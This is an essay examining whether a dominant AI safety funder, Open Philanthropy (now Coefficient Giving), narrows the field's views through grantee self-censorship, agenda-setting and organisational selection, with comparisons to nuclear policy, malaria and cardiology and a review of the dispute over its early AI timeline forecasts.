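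A grantmaker's staff can also guess at what their donor wants. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises an interview with Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and often criticises Open Philanthropy. Habryka says that the donor Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or 2024, and that projects then had to pose an obviously low risk to it, not just a low risk in fact. If that is right, some projects went unfunded because staff expected Moskovitz to object, whether or not he would have. This is one critic's account, and it concerns reputation. A project can more easily go against a donor's wishes about his reputation than against his views on when transformative AI will arrive.

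### What grantees keep to themselves

Open Philanthropy says in the same essay that "by default, we do not get much pushback," and it worried that it was making mistakes that other people could see. Grantees often fear that they will lose their funding if they criticize a funder. To encourage criticism, staff asked people what they would complain about at the water cooler, sought out people who were habitually blunt or too powerful to care, and periodically surveyed grantees, with the option to answer anonymously. Publishing the anonymous and signed answers side by side would have been a good way to test whether grantees were censoring themselves.

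The most complete study of self-censorship comes from nuclear weapons policy. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and found that effectively all of them took money from companies that make nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. In 2020 and 2021 they interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked about ever avoiding a topic because donors or managers wouldn't like it, one analyst answered "all the time". A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said recipients know that they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal".

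The researchers acknowledge that thirteen interviews can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is, particularly as some interviewees suggested others to interview. They also have a position of their own, since their programme refuses money from parties with a stake in the subject, according to Egeland and Pelopidas in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*.

An AI safety funder has less reason than a weapons manufacturer to discourage disagreement. The manufacturer has a conclusion it wants to hear, and one sponsor told the researchers that it gave money partly so that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. A philanthropist who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe mainly wants to be right about when AI will arrive, and is worse off if grantees hide evidence of a mistake. That is presumably why Open Philanthropy sought criticism. But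 a grantee with staff to pay may still keep quiet, because misjudging how the funder will react could lose them a grant.

In the nuclear interviews, one analyst found it somewhat reassuring that their main funder couldn't easily pull its money, which suggests that long grants might bring some of the benefits people expect from a split budget. Interviewees disagreed about having several donors. One thought it increased intellectual freedom, while another thought it forced analysts to water down their arguments until they offended nobody.

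In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser set out in *lukeprog's quick takes* to correct misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, where his team recommended grants for AI governance and policy. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with its strong critics, but his best guess was that Good Ventures was much less willing to, and that publicly criticising it or Moskovitz could well decide whether a grant went through. He cited no case, but grantees who share his guess have a reason to stay quiet whether or not it is true.

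Muehlhauser later posted a long list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies. Two names had to be removed because they were journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list still shows that grantees were willing to criticise powerful companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. But criticising a company is safer than criticising the people who decide on the next grant, so the list is weak evidence that grantees would contest the funder's own forecasts.

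Disagreement among the staff is better counter-evidence. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view of the risk and that staff often disagreed, even over which AI grants were worth making. His inside view since 2010, based only on his own reasoning, was that if anyone built superintelligence under roughly current conditions, probably everyone would die or lose nearly all power. His view after weighing other people's opinions was more agnostic. So a senior employee of the funder was deferring to the field, the reverse of what premise 2 describes. A grantee who wanted to adopt "the funder's view" would also have had trouble finding out what it was, unless they took the view of whoever handled their grant.

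### Who chooses the questions

The best measurements of agenda-setting come from medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also estimated, from scientists' decisions about whether to apply, that they would expect about $4 million in exchange for changing their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

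This is reassuring for anyone who worries that funders can redirect researchers at will, but it may be less so for AI safety. NIH applicants have long, specialised training and can often apply for another grant that suits their existing work, while many AI safety researchers are new to the field and have fewer other sources of funding. And if AI arrives by 2030, an effect that lasts four or five years isn't temporary in practice. Steering a field can also be good when the funder has chosen well. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the academic version of the study, Myers found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

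Malaria research is the best-known case of a single philanthropist dominating a field. Between 2000 and early 2008, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation put about $1.2 billion into it. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year. Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained in a memo to his director-general that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel". He argued that because their funding was linked, each had a reason to protect the others' work, and the WHO struggled to find independent reviewers. McNeil (2008) reported the memo and the replies to it in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*.

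Kochi's example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies get doses of an old malaria drug when they come for vaccinations. Early studies found about 25% fewer cases of malaria. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could in rare cases kill, and resistance to it was growing. When the WHO hesitated to recommend IPTi, Kochi wrote, it met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it backed.

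Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged a lot of outside review. A WHO spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department and said the committees that set WHO policy included people without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, told McNeil that Kochi was "dead right" and that groupthink had taken hold in the policy groups the foundation financed. But he blamed it on fear of one senior official, not the foundation. If he was right, the remedy was to replace that official, and spreading the same money over more kinds of malaria research would have done little.

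Scientists may have backed IPTi for the same reasons the foundation did, or because they had spent years working on it, so none of this shows that they believed in it because the foundation paid them. Recipients of large Gates malaria grants also defended the foundation in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They disputed a critical analysis of its giving, objecting in part that the analysis undercounted recipients in developing countries. They might well have written the same letter out of either admiration or fear, so their support is weak evidence either way.

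The foundation's goal of eradicating malaria is a more revealing example, because what researchers worked on differed from what they expected. In 2007 Melinda Gates said that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria". According to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*, this helped start a shift across the field, which had been cautious about aiming for full eradication. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes the foundation's new emphasis on a vaccine that wouldn't protect the person who received it but would stop mosquitoes from carrying the parasite to anyone else. Such a vaccine makes sense mainly if the aim is to eliminate the disease. Yet a March 2008 report, reposted by IDDO, a group that shares data on infectious diseases, found that virtually no experts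 expected eradication within the Gateses' lifetimes. Kochi thought the goal was counterproductive.

So a dominant funder could redirect a field towards an outcome that its experts thought was very far off. Some of them may have accepted the funder's forecast later, but at first they adopted its agenda without believing the forecast. The same could happen in AI safety, with researchers working to a funder's timeline that they privately think is wrong.

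Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy in 2019. Open Philanthropy cared most about global catastrophic biological risks, meaning outbreaks or attacks severe enough to threaten civilisation. Lentzos considered these among the least likely of the dangers that biosecurity covers, which also include natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. She argued that Open Philanthropy's funding was taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity and might "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She also thought Open Philanthropy had gained power faster than scholars could examine its effects.

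There is some evidence for the redirection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an established security organisation, used a $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy to expand its work on catastrophic biological risks over three years. After talking privately with biosecurity researchers, one forum user concluded that a single funder could strongly influence a field's direction. The researchers were glad of the money but wary of the sudden change in what was easiest to fund. But the NTI grant also paid for work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and to reduce threats from powerful actors. Lentzos has argued elsewhere that states are a more serious concern than terrorists, so at least part of the money went towards work close to her own priorities.

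An adviser to philanthropists objected that her argument implied the same researchers were both highly talented and easily swayed. If able people changed direction after hearing Open Philanthropy's reasons, he said, perhaps the reasons were good. He had a point, but able people also need salaries, and nobody can tell from a change of topic whether the reasons or the money moved them. He also noted, correctly, that governments and other funders push researchers in particular directions too, but that helps only if the funders push in different directions.

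Five years later, biosecurity experts hadn't converged on one opinion. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen of them. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024) presents some of the results and stresses that the experts disagreed. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Lentzos's warning. But the interviewers granted everyone anonymity so that they would speak candidly, which suggests that some experts wouldn't have voiced their disagreement under their own names.

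Secrecy also causes deference in biosecurity, where experts avoid publishing details that could help someone build a weapon. Some people in effective altruism complained that junior members deferred to senior ones without understanding their reasons, and that Open Philanthropy's staff were especially cautious and too busy to explain themselves. Arguments about AI timelines, by contrast, are mostly public. Anyone who doubts the biological anchors report can read it and change the inputs, although this takes much more effort than remembering its estimate of 2050.

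Money is only one of several things that could make people in AI safety think alike. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that reproduces its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes their study as a warning of epistemic monoculture, but the study by Ahmed and colleagues doesn't measure how much a grant changes anyone's beliefs. Much of what they describe would continue under a split budget, because researchers would still read the same forums and take advice from the same people.

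Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work alongside one another. It also gives one example of possible agenda-setting. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership "and associated grantmakers", and thinks the surge is misguided. This is one critic's explanation, and the method's early results could also have attracted people. Transformer is itself a counterexample to strong self-censorship, because it published a long criticism of the field's closed circle, including its funders, although its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

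Open Philanthropy also paid people to argue with its forecasts. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which took entries from September 2022 to May 2023, awarded $225,000 to six entries that raised new considerations about AI timelines and AI risk. A funder that wanted deference would be unlikely to do this. But Open Philanthropy still chose the questions, and one critic objected that a foundation would normally fill most of the judging panel with outsiders. A contest like this can correct a funder's forecast, but if an entrant is right and fails to persuade the judges, the funder will keep betting on the wrong forecast.

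## How funding decides which organisations survive

Even if a funder persuades nobody, its grants can change which forecasts are common in a field, because they affect who gets hired and which groups grow (premise 3). Suppose a field has two schools of thought with 100 researchers each, one expecting AI soon and the other expecting it late. A funder prefers the first school's projects, so that school grows by 30% a year, while the second only replaces people who leave. After five years the first has 100 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 371 researchers and the second still has 100, so the first school's share has risen from 50% to 79%. A survey would show a big shift towards short timelines, though nobody has changed their mind.

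Nobody in this example loses a job, either. The result depends only on how fast the schools grow relative to each other. If they grow at annual rates *a* and *b*, the ratio of their sizes after *t* years is ((1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*))ᵗ. If the second school had grown by 20% a year, the split would have been about 60% to 40%. An organisation in a fast-growing field can expand every year and still become marginal, so counting closures will miss much of the effect of a funder's preferences.

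### Industrial selection

The best account of this mechanism is Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), which describes how drug companies shifted cardiologists' views of a class of heart drugs without corrupting anyone. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so many doctors expected drugs that steadied the heartbeat to prevent attacks. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted trials that counted deaths, which would take years. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

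The companies paid for the second kind of study. The researchers they funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels, and in time even researchers without industry money used their measure. When Winkle, an early enthusiast, began to find signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, but by then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people. Morganroth could honestly say that money hadn't changed his views, because he had held them before the companies hired him.

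To rule out unconscious bias among the funded researchers, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 rational researchers who ignore who pays them. The researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50%. They measure success in slightly different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. In each round, everyone runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, shares the results with the others and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Occasionally a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the methods of an existing researcher and is more likely to copy a productive one.

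A company then enters and pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round by anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. The extra trials produce more flattering results and lead more newcomers to learn the flattering method. The community becomes less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and that likelihood falls further the more the company pays.

Adding a second, independent funder could make matters worse. When that funder backed the most productive researchers, it gave more money to the company's favourites, who were productive because the company had paid for their trials. The second funder helped only if it ignored company-funded trials when it compared applicants. A new AI safety donor could make the same mistake by backing the groups with the longest publication lists, if those groups had published so much because Coefficient Giving funded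 them first.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to research on technology companies and adds that the effect may last a long time because funded scientists get promoted to prestigious positions.

The model fits AI safety imperfectly because its company always favours the worse option, whereas a philanthropist backs a forecast because it seems right. If the forecast is right, the same process would presumably lead the field to the truth sooner. The model also doesn't show that variety is good in itself. Even without a company, communities with more varied methods were less likely to settle on the better option, because more of their members had misleading methods. Holman and Bruner therefore give good support to premise 3, but little to premise 4, that uniformity is harmful.

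### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the best-documented test of premise 3 in AI safety. In 2016 it worked mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical research into how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant so far, but its plans for growth still assumed that other donors would keep giving.

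Open Philanthropy explained the decision at unusual length. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics had reviewed MIRI's recent work. The advisers' overall impression was that a bright but unsupervised graduate student might have produced it in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they discussed the work for longer than they had time to. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner put mainstream researchers off the whole subject. It thought there was a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

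A forecast played a part in the decision. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. But this objection matters most to someone who expects AI early, and a funder betting on long timelines would have given it little weight and had a reason to make the grant larger. The low opinion of the research and the concern about appearances explain the size of the grant much better than a timeline does.

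One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI resembles the argument for spreading bets. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought such intellectual diversity was valuable in the field. It also acknowledged that its own assessment might be wrong. It therefore funded research it doubted, but gave only a third of what it might have given.

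Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was one very favourable review, by a respected machine learning researcher, of MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, though most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. A single reviewer had helped to raise Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI by 150%, which shows how much can depend on a dominant funder's choice of advisers.

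A committee handled Open Philanthropy's next two grants to MIRI. The first was $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). Open Philanthropy set the second, $7.7 million in 2020, by combining the committee members' judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's money now covered roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

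Open Philanthropy's money couldn't sustain MIRI's research once the people doing it had lost faith in it. MIRI began scaling the research back in late 2020, within months of its largest grant. MIRI (2024) explains that it came to think research on making AI safe, including its own, was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster. In 2023 it began to turn to public communication and policy, hoping to persuade governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.

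MIRI survived on reserves. It has spent between $5 million and $8 million a year since 2019. According to MIRI (2025), donations in 2020 and 2021 were so generous that it didn't need to run a fundraiser for six years. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts MIRI's 2021 revenue at $25.6 million, including cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. That is more than three times the most MIRI has spent in any year since 2019. At the end of 2024 it still had $16 million, enough for about two years.

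MIRI had a harder time when it finally asked the public for money. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in December 2025 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, for a total of 57% of the target. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

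MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation with unfashionable views that survived on other donors' money. Those views are more about how AI will turn out than when it will arrive, though Yudkowsky also rejected Open Philanthropy's long timelines. Few organisations could copy MIRI, which had a famous founder and wealthy admirers and received large gifts during a cryptocurrency boom. Small donors alone would have covered about a quarter of its 2025 spending. Its largest recent gift came from the man whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so its independence from that fortune was partly temporary.

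### Cuts that had nothing to do with forecasts

In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, including the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals, and research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. It explained that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they were "more bought in" on. Good Ventures made the decision without the staff of Open Philanthropy, and told grantees that it was not a judgement on the value of their work.

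Moskovitz later said that "PR risk" was too narrow an explanation, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were scarcer than money. He did worry that research on AI consciousness would make people think of the *Terminator* films whenever they heard about AI risk. In these remarks, he did not mention any forecast of when AI would arrive.

Critics of the cuts complained that a group could lose funding even for unrelated work because it was linked to an unwelcome idea. Moskovitz replied, in effect, that he had used broad strokes because he didn't have time to examine every case. If the critics are right, a funder could accidentally remove an unusual forecast from a field. People with unpopular views on one subject quite often have them on others too, so a funder who drops someone over one view may also be dropping their forecast.

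By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly reversed course and was again open to funding research on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. A large organisation with reserves could wait that long, but a small group with no other funder might already have closed, and the reversal wouldn't have brought its staff back.

A funder can make its exit easier to survive by leaving slowly. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made a final grant of $1.87 million to the Center for AI Safety, enough to run it for about a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The announcement didn't say why Open Philanthropy was leaving. The centre carried on, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave $2.7 million to it and its political arm. An organisation of this size could survive losing its largest funder with a year's notice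 and a second funder that liked its work.

Organisations funded by FTX had no warning of its collapse. Redwood Research had received $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in July 2022, four months earlier. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3 million the next, and it is now one of the field's largest independent groups. Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, kept Redwood going after another funder failed. This is a point in favour of concentrated funding, although Redwood would have been just as safe with several medium-sized funders.

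The dominant funder, Open Philanthropy, was also affected. In November 2022, it paused its grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI, because FTX had failed and shares in Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth, had fallen. According to the Longterm Wiki, it then began ranking projects to set a new bar for funding. In the smaller Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report, a grantmaker looking back on a $200,000 grant thought the same sum was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago".

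Forecasts had no part in FTX's collapse, but they could have influenced which organisations survived it. A funder with plenty of money can pay for its second choices as well as its favourites. When money is short, it has to rank them, and even a mild preference for one AI timeline can decide whether a group gets anything. Whether this happened in 2022 is unknown.

### Whether money leads research or follows it

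Individual cases can't show whether funders usually steer a field or mostly back what researchers are already doing. The 2026 genealogy of AI safety is the most ambitious attempt to find out. It lists 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, publications, grants and closures, each with a link to evidence. The events involve 129 organisations and people in 18 research directions. To measure researchers' attention, its compiler counted preprints that contained certain key phrases.

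The main finding is that money and attention rarely move together, and one often trails the other by years. The order varies between directions.

| Direction | Grants listed | Research | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | About $1M in total | 69 papers in 2021, 657 in 2025 | Research |
| Evaluations | None before 2024, then about $97M | Specialist groups from 2022 | Research |
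| AI control | $9.4M to Redwood in 2021 | Agenda worked out by 2023 | Money |
| Governance | $0.4M in 2018, $18.4M in 2023 | Publications lagged behind grants | Money |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | None | 25 papers in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | Research |

Interpretability appears to have had 37 times as much attention as its grants would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar, but those grants exclude most of the money spent on it. AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, and investors put $50 million into one start-up, Goodfire, about 48 times the grants listed. Companies also paid for most of the work on human feedback. Researchers in both areas could work without philanthropic funding, so a philanthropist's forecast would have had little effect on how many people worked there.

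Open Philanthropy was funding Redwood two years before Redwood had fully worked out AI control, its agenda for keeping untrustworthy systems in check. The funder had backed a group of people, who then developed a new research direction it couldn't have requested in advance. Funding may often lead research in this way, by determining who has a salary and time to think, with less influence over what they come up with.

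The dataset is too limited to settle the question. It contains 79 grants, or fewer than five for each direction, and $84 million isn't assigned to a particular safety direction. The preprint counts depend heavily on the search terms. The compiler also warns that explanations of cause are interpretation, and at least one looks doubtful, the claim that agent foundations declined because donors lost interest in abstract theory. MIRI, the main group in the area, cut its research while its largest grant was still funding it.

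The data also doesn't show directly whether losing a grant closes an organisation, because recipients appear only in free-text notes and forecasts don't appear at all. But it lists three closures in more than twenty years, and none was a nonprofit that shut because a philanthropist withdrew. The three were the FTX Future Fund, a safety team inside OpenAI, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money.

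That counts against a literal reading of premise 3, but less than it seems to, because small groups can fold without anyone recording it and projects that never got a first grant leave no trace. The same data show 24 new organisations in 2024 alone. If a funder's forecast shapes the field, it probably does so mostly when organisations are starting out, when founders need their first year of salaries and have no reserves, reputation or other donors. Someone who wanted to teach high-school students about AI safety and couldn't get a grant would most likely take another job.

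### When a dominant funder or scientist leaves

In the late 2010s, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, provided about half of the philanthropic money in nuclear security, close to Coefficient Giving's share in AI safety today. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after about $30 million in final grants. An outside evaluation had found no clear path to the foundation's main goal, which concerned the material used to make nuclear weapons.

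MacArthur's decision to stop funding nuclear work rested more on a forecast of its own chances of success than on a forecast of the danger, since it hadn't concluded that nuclear war was unlikely. The reason hardly mattered to grantees, and other donors didn't fully replace the lost money. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, months after MacArthur announced its exit, and nuclear expertise was suddenly in demand just as the field's largest private funder was leaving. The field survived because governments, universities and other foundations still employed nuclear experts. But the episode shows how badly timed a funder's exit can be, even when it makes final grants to soften the loss. A funder that dropped all long-timeline work in AI safety would run the same risk if AI progress then stalled.

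A dominant figure's departure can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading figure lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the speciality, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more on average. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field. They were also slower to enter where the scientist's former collaborators were close-knit or had influence over grants and journals.

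These stars were gatekeepers rather than funders, a difference that matters for AI safety. When a star scientist dies, newcomers can still apply for the field's public money, whereas MacArthur took its money with it when it left. A grantmaker that keeps its budget the same but stops favouring one school comes closer to the conditions Azoulay and his colleagues studied, provided the people now choosing the grants aren't close allies of the old favourites.

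## The dispute over Open Philanthropy's early timeline forecasts

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly asked people with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy to correct what he had been saying about it in private. Karnofsky replied, as did several researchers whose work the organisation had funded. Their exchange is the most direct test in AI safety of premises 2 and 3, because the funder's forecast is on record and some of the people it might have influenced took part. But most of the evidence comes from memory, and almost everyone who offered it has a stake in the answer.

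### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky says he believes that until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had a median forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was about 30 years away. He believes they also put the chance of AI ruining humanity's future below 10%. In his view, these beliefs controlled the funding, and Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

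His main examples are the biological anchors report on timelines and, on danger, a report in which Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky accuses Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", breaking an outcome into many steps, giving each a modest-looking probability and multiplying them to get a very small one. For example, six steps at 60% each give a total probability of under 5%.

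Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if evidence from before ChatGPT showed that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation and publicity behind their views. He would not count internal debates, forum posts by mid-level staff or talks by invited dissenters, because an organisation can tolerate disagreement without acting on it.

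He also ruled out public statements that gave early AI a 10% chance. He compared them to an announcement on a sinking ship, where an expert in an expensive suit interrupts the person directing passengers to the lifeboats to say there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

He chose ChatGPT as the cut-off because he suspects that Open Philanthropy had settled on whichever opinions would draw the least contempt from people it cared about. After ChatGPT made short timelines respectable, the organisation could hold them without risking that contempt, so its later opinions are not evidence of how it formed its earlier ones.

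The test is demanding but mostly fair. Its weakness is that it excludes the 10% statements. Mentioning a 10% chance of early AI matters little by itself, but a funder that spends most of its money on that chance has made a large bet on early AI, and the statement is the reason for the bet.

### How the biological anchors report reached 2050

Cotra's report came from a team that Open Philanthropy set up around 2019 to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the staff's views on AI even if they didn't trust the staff, and then either accept those views or explain where they went wrong.

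Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone would be able to afford it. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many a transformative AI would need, so Cotra used six guesses, most of them based on biology.

| Guess | Reasoning | FLOP needed with 2020 methods |
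|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours or weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting years | 10³⁸ |
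| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ |

She gave each guess a weight, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, training budgets would grow and better algorithms would reduce the computation required. She estimated a 50% chance that someone could afford enough computation by around 2050.

The odder guesses hardly affected the result, though they attracted most of the ridicule. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Cotra's serious mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real rate was about 200%. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and warned that she had studied this part least. Together with smaller errors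 in the same direction, this led her to expect the effective computation behind the largest models to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

Suppose that transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective computation as GPT-3. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later than the 22-year figure implies, partly because her model assumed that spending would slow as it reached the limits of the world economy. The analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into an updated version of the model and got 2030.

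Yudkowsky treats 2050 as a forecast of AGI, but Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. As the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out in a reply, this meant AI capable of speeding up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Barnett's own median for that is still around 2045.

Other Open Philanthropy reports gave both longer and shorter timelines than Cotra's. Tom Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors" estimated the chance of AGI largely from the record of other ambitious research efforts and implied considerably longer timelines. A later report by Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022.

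Davidson's second report appeared two months after ChatGPT, so it seems to fail Yudkowsky's test. But an engineer who worked on it replied that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. Another commenter found it implausible that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines were respectable, because a big, dysfunctional organisation would have needed much longer than two months to notice the change in mood, reverse its policy and get a long technical report through its communications staff. The report shows that Open Philanthropy was paying for work on shorter timelines before the cut-off, though it hadn't yet promoted the result.

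### Whether long timelines controlled the grants

The best evidence against the charge is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), published nearly ten years before Yudkowsky made it. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He called very high uncertainty the only defensible position, but added that Open Philanthropy would not have given the cause such high priority without this forecast. In a companion essay, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described his views as "fairly representative" of those of other staff working on AI.

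For the estimate, Karnofsky looked at surveys of AI researchers but thought most of the answers were off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three technical advisers who were also close friends. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of relying on three fairly junior researchers who didn't represent their field. A funder can easily be wrong when it relies on so few people, but in this case the advisers led Open Philanthropy to take the possibility of AI arriving early more seriously than most experts did at the time.

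Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees, argued that the funder had acted on the possibility of early AI as well as writing about it. Many of its staff thought that a future with early AI and a high risk of disaster would be easier to influence than one with later AI and a lower risk, and they chose grants accordingly. His impression was that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived in under 30 years and the risk was above 10%. If the staff had chosen grants on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years off, he said, the programme would have looked completely different.

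A funder can publish a median forecast that puts AI decades away and still spend all its money on grants suited to AI arriving early, if those grants do enough good. Anyone who inferred its bets from its median would then wrongly conclude that it was betting on late arrival.

Karnofsky argued similarly in his reply to Yudkowsky that a funder can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast, just as a trader can decide whether to buy a share without a full probability distribution over its future price. He has since come to think AGI is more likely than not by about 2031. But he thinks Open Philanthropy would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines. Many of them wanted it to spend more on alignment research and less on policy, and some wanted it to fund almost anything that could plausibly use the money.

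Neither man fully answers the charge. Shlegeris said he had backed up only some of his claims, and he based his estimate of where the money went on impression rather than a count of grants. Karnofsky's 2016 statement can be used to support the charge as well as to rebut it. If a 10% chance was enough to make AI a priority, a 40% chance would presumably have justified a larger AI budget at the expense of other causes. His forecast may therefore have limited the size of the AI safety programme even if it didn't determine what the programme funded.

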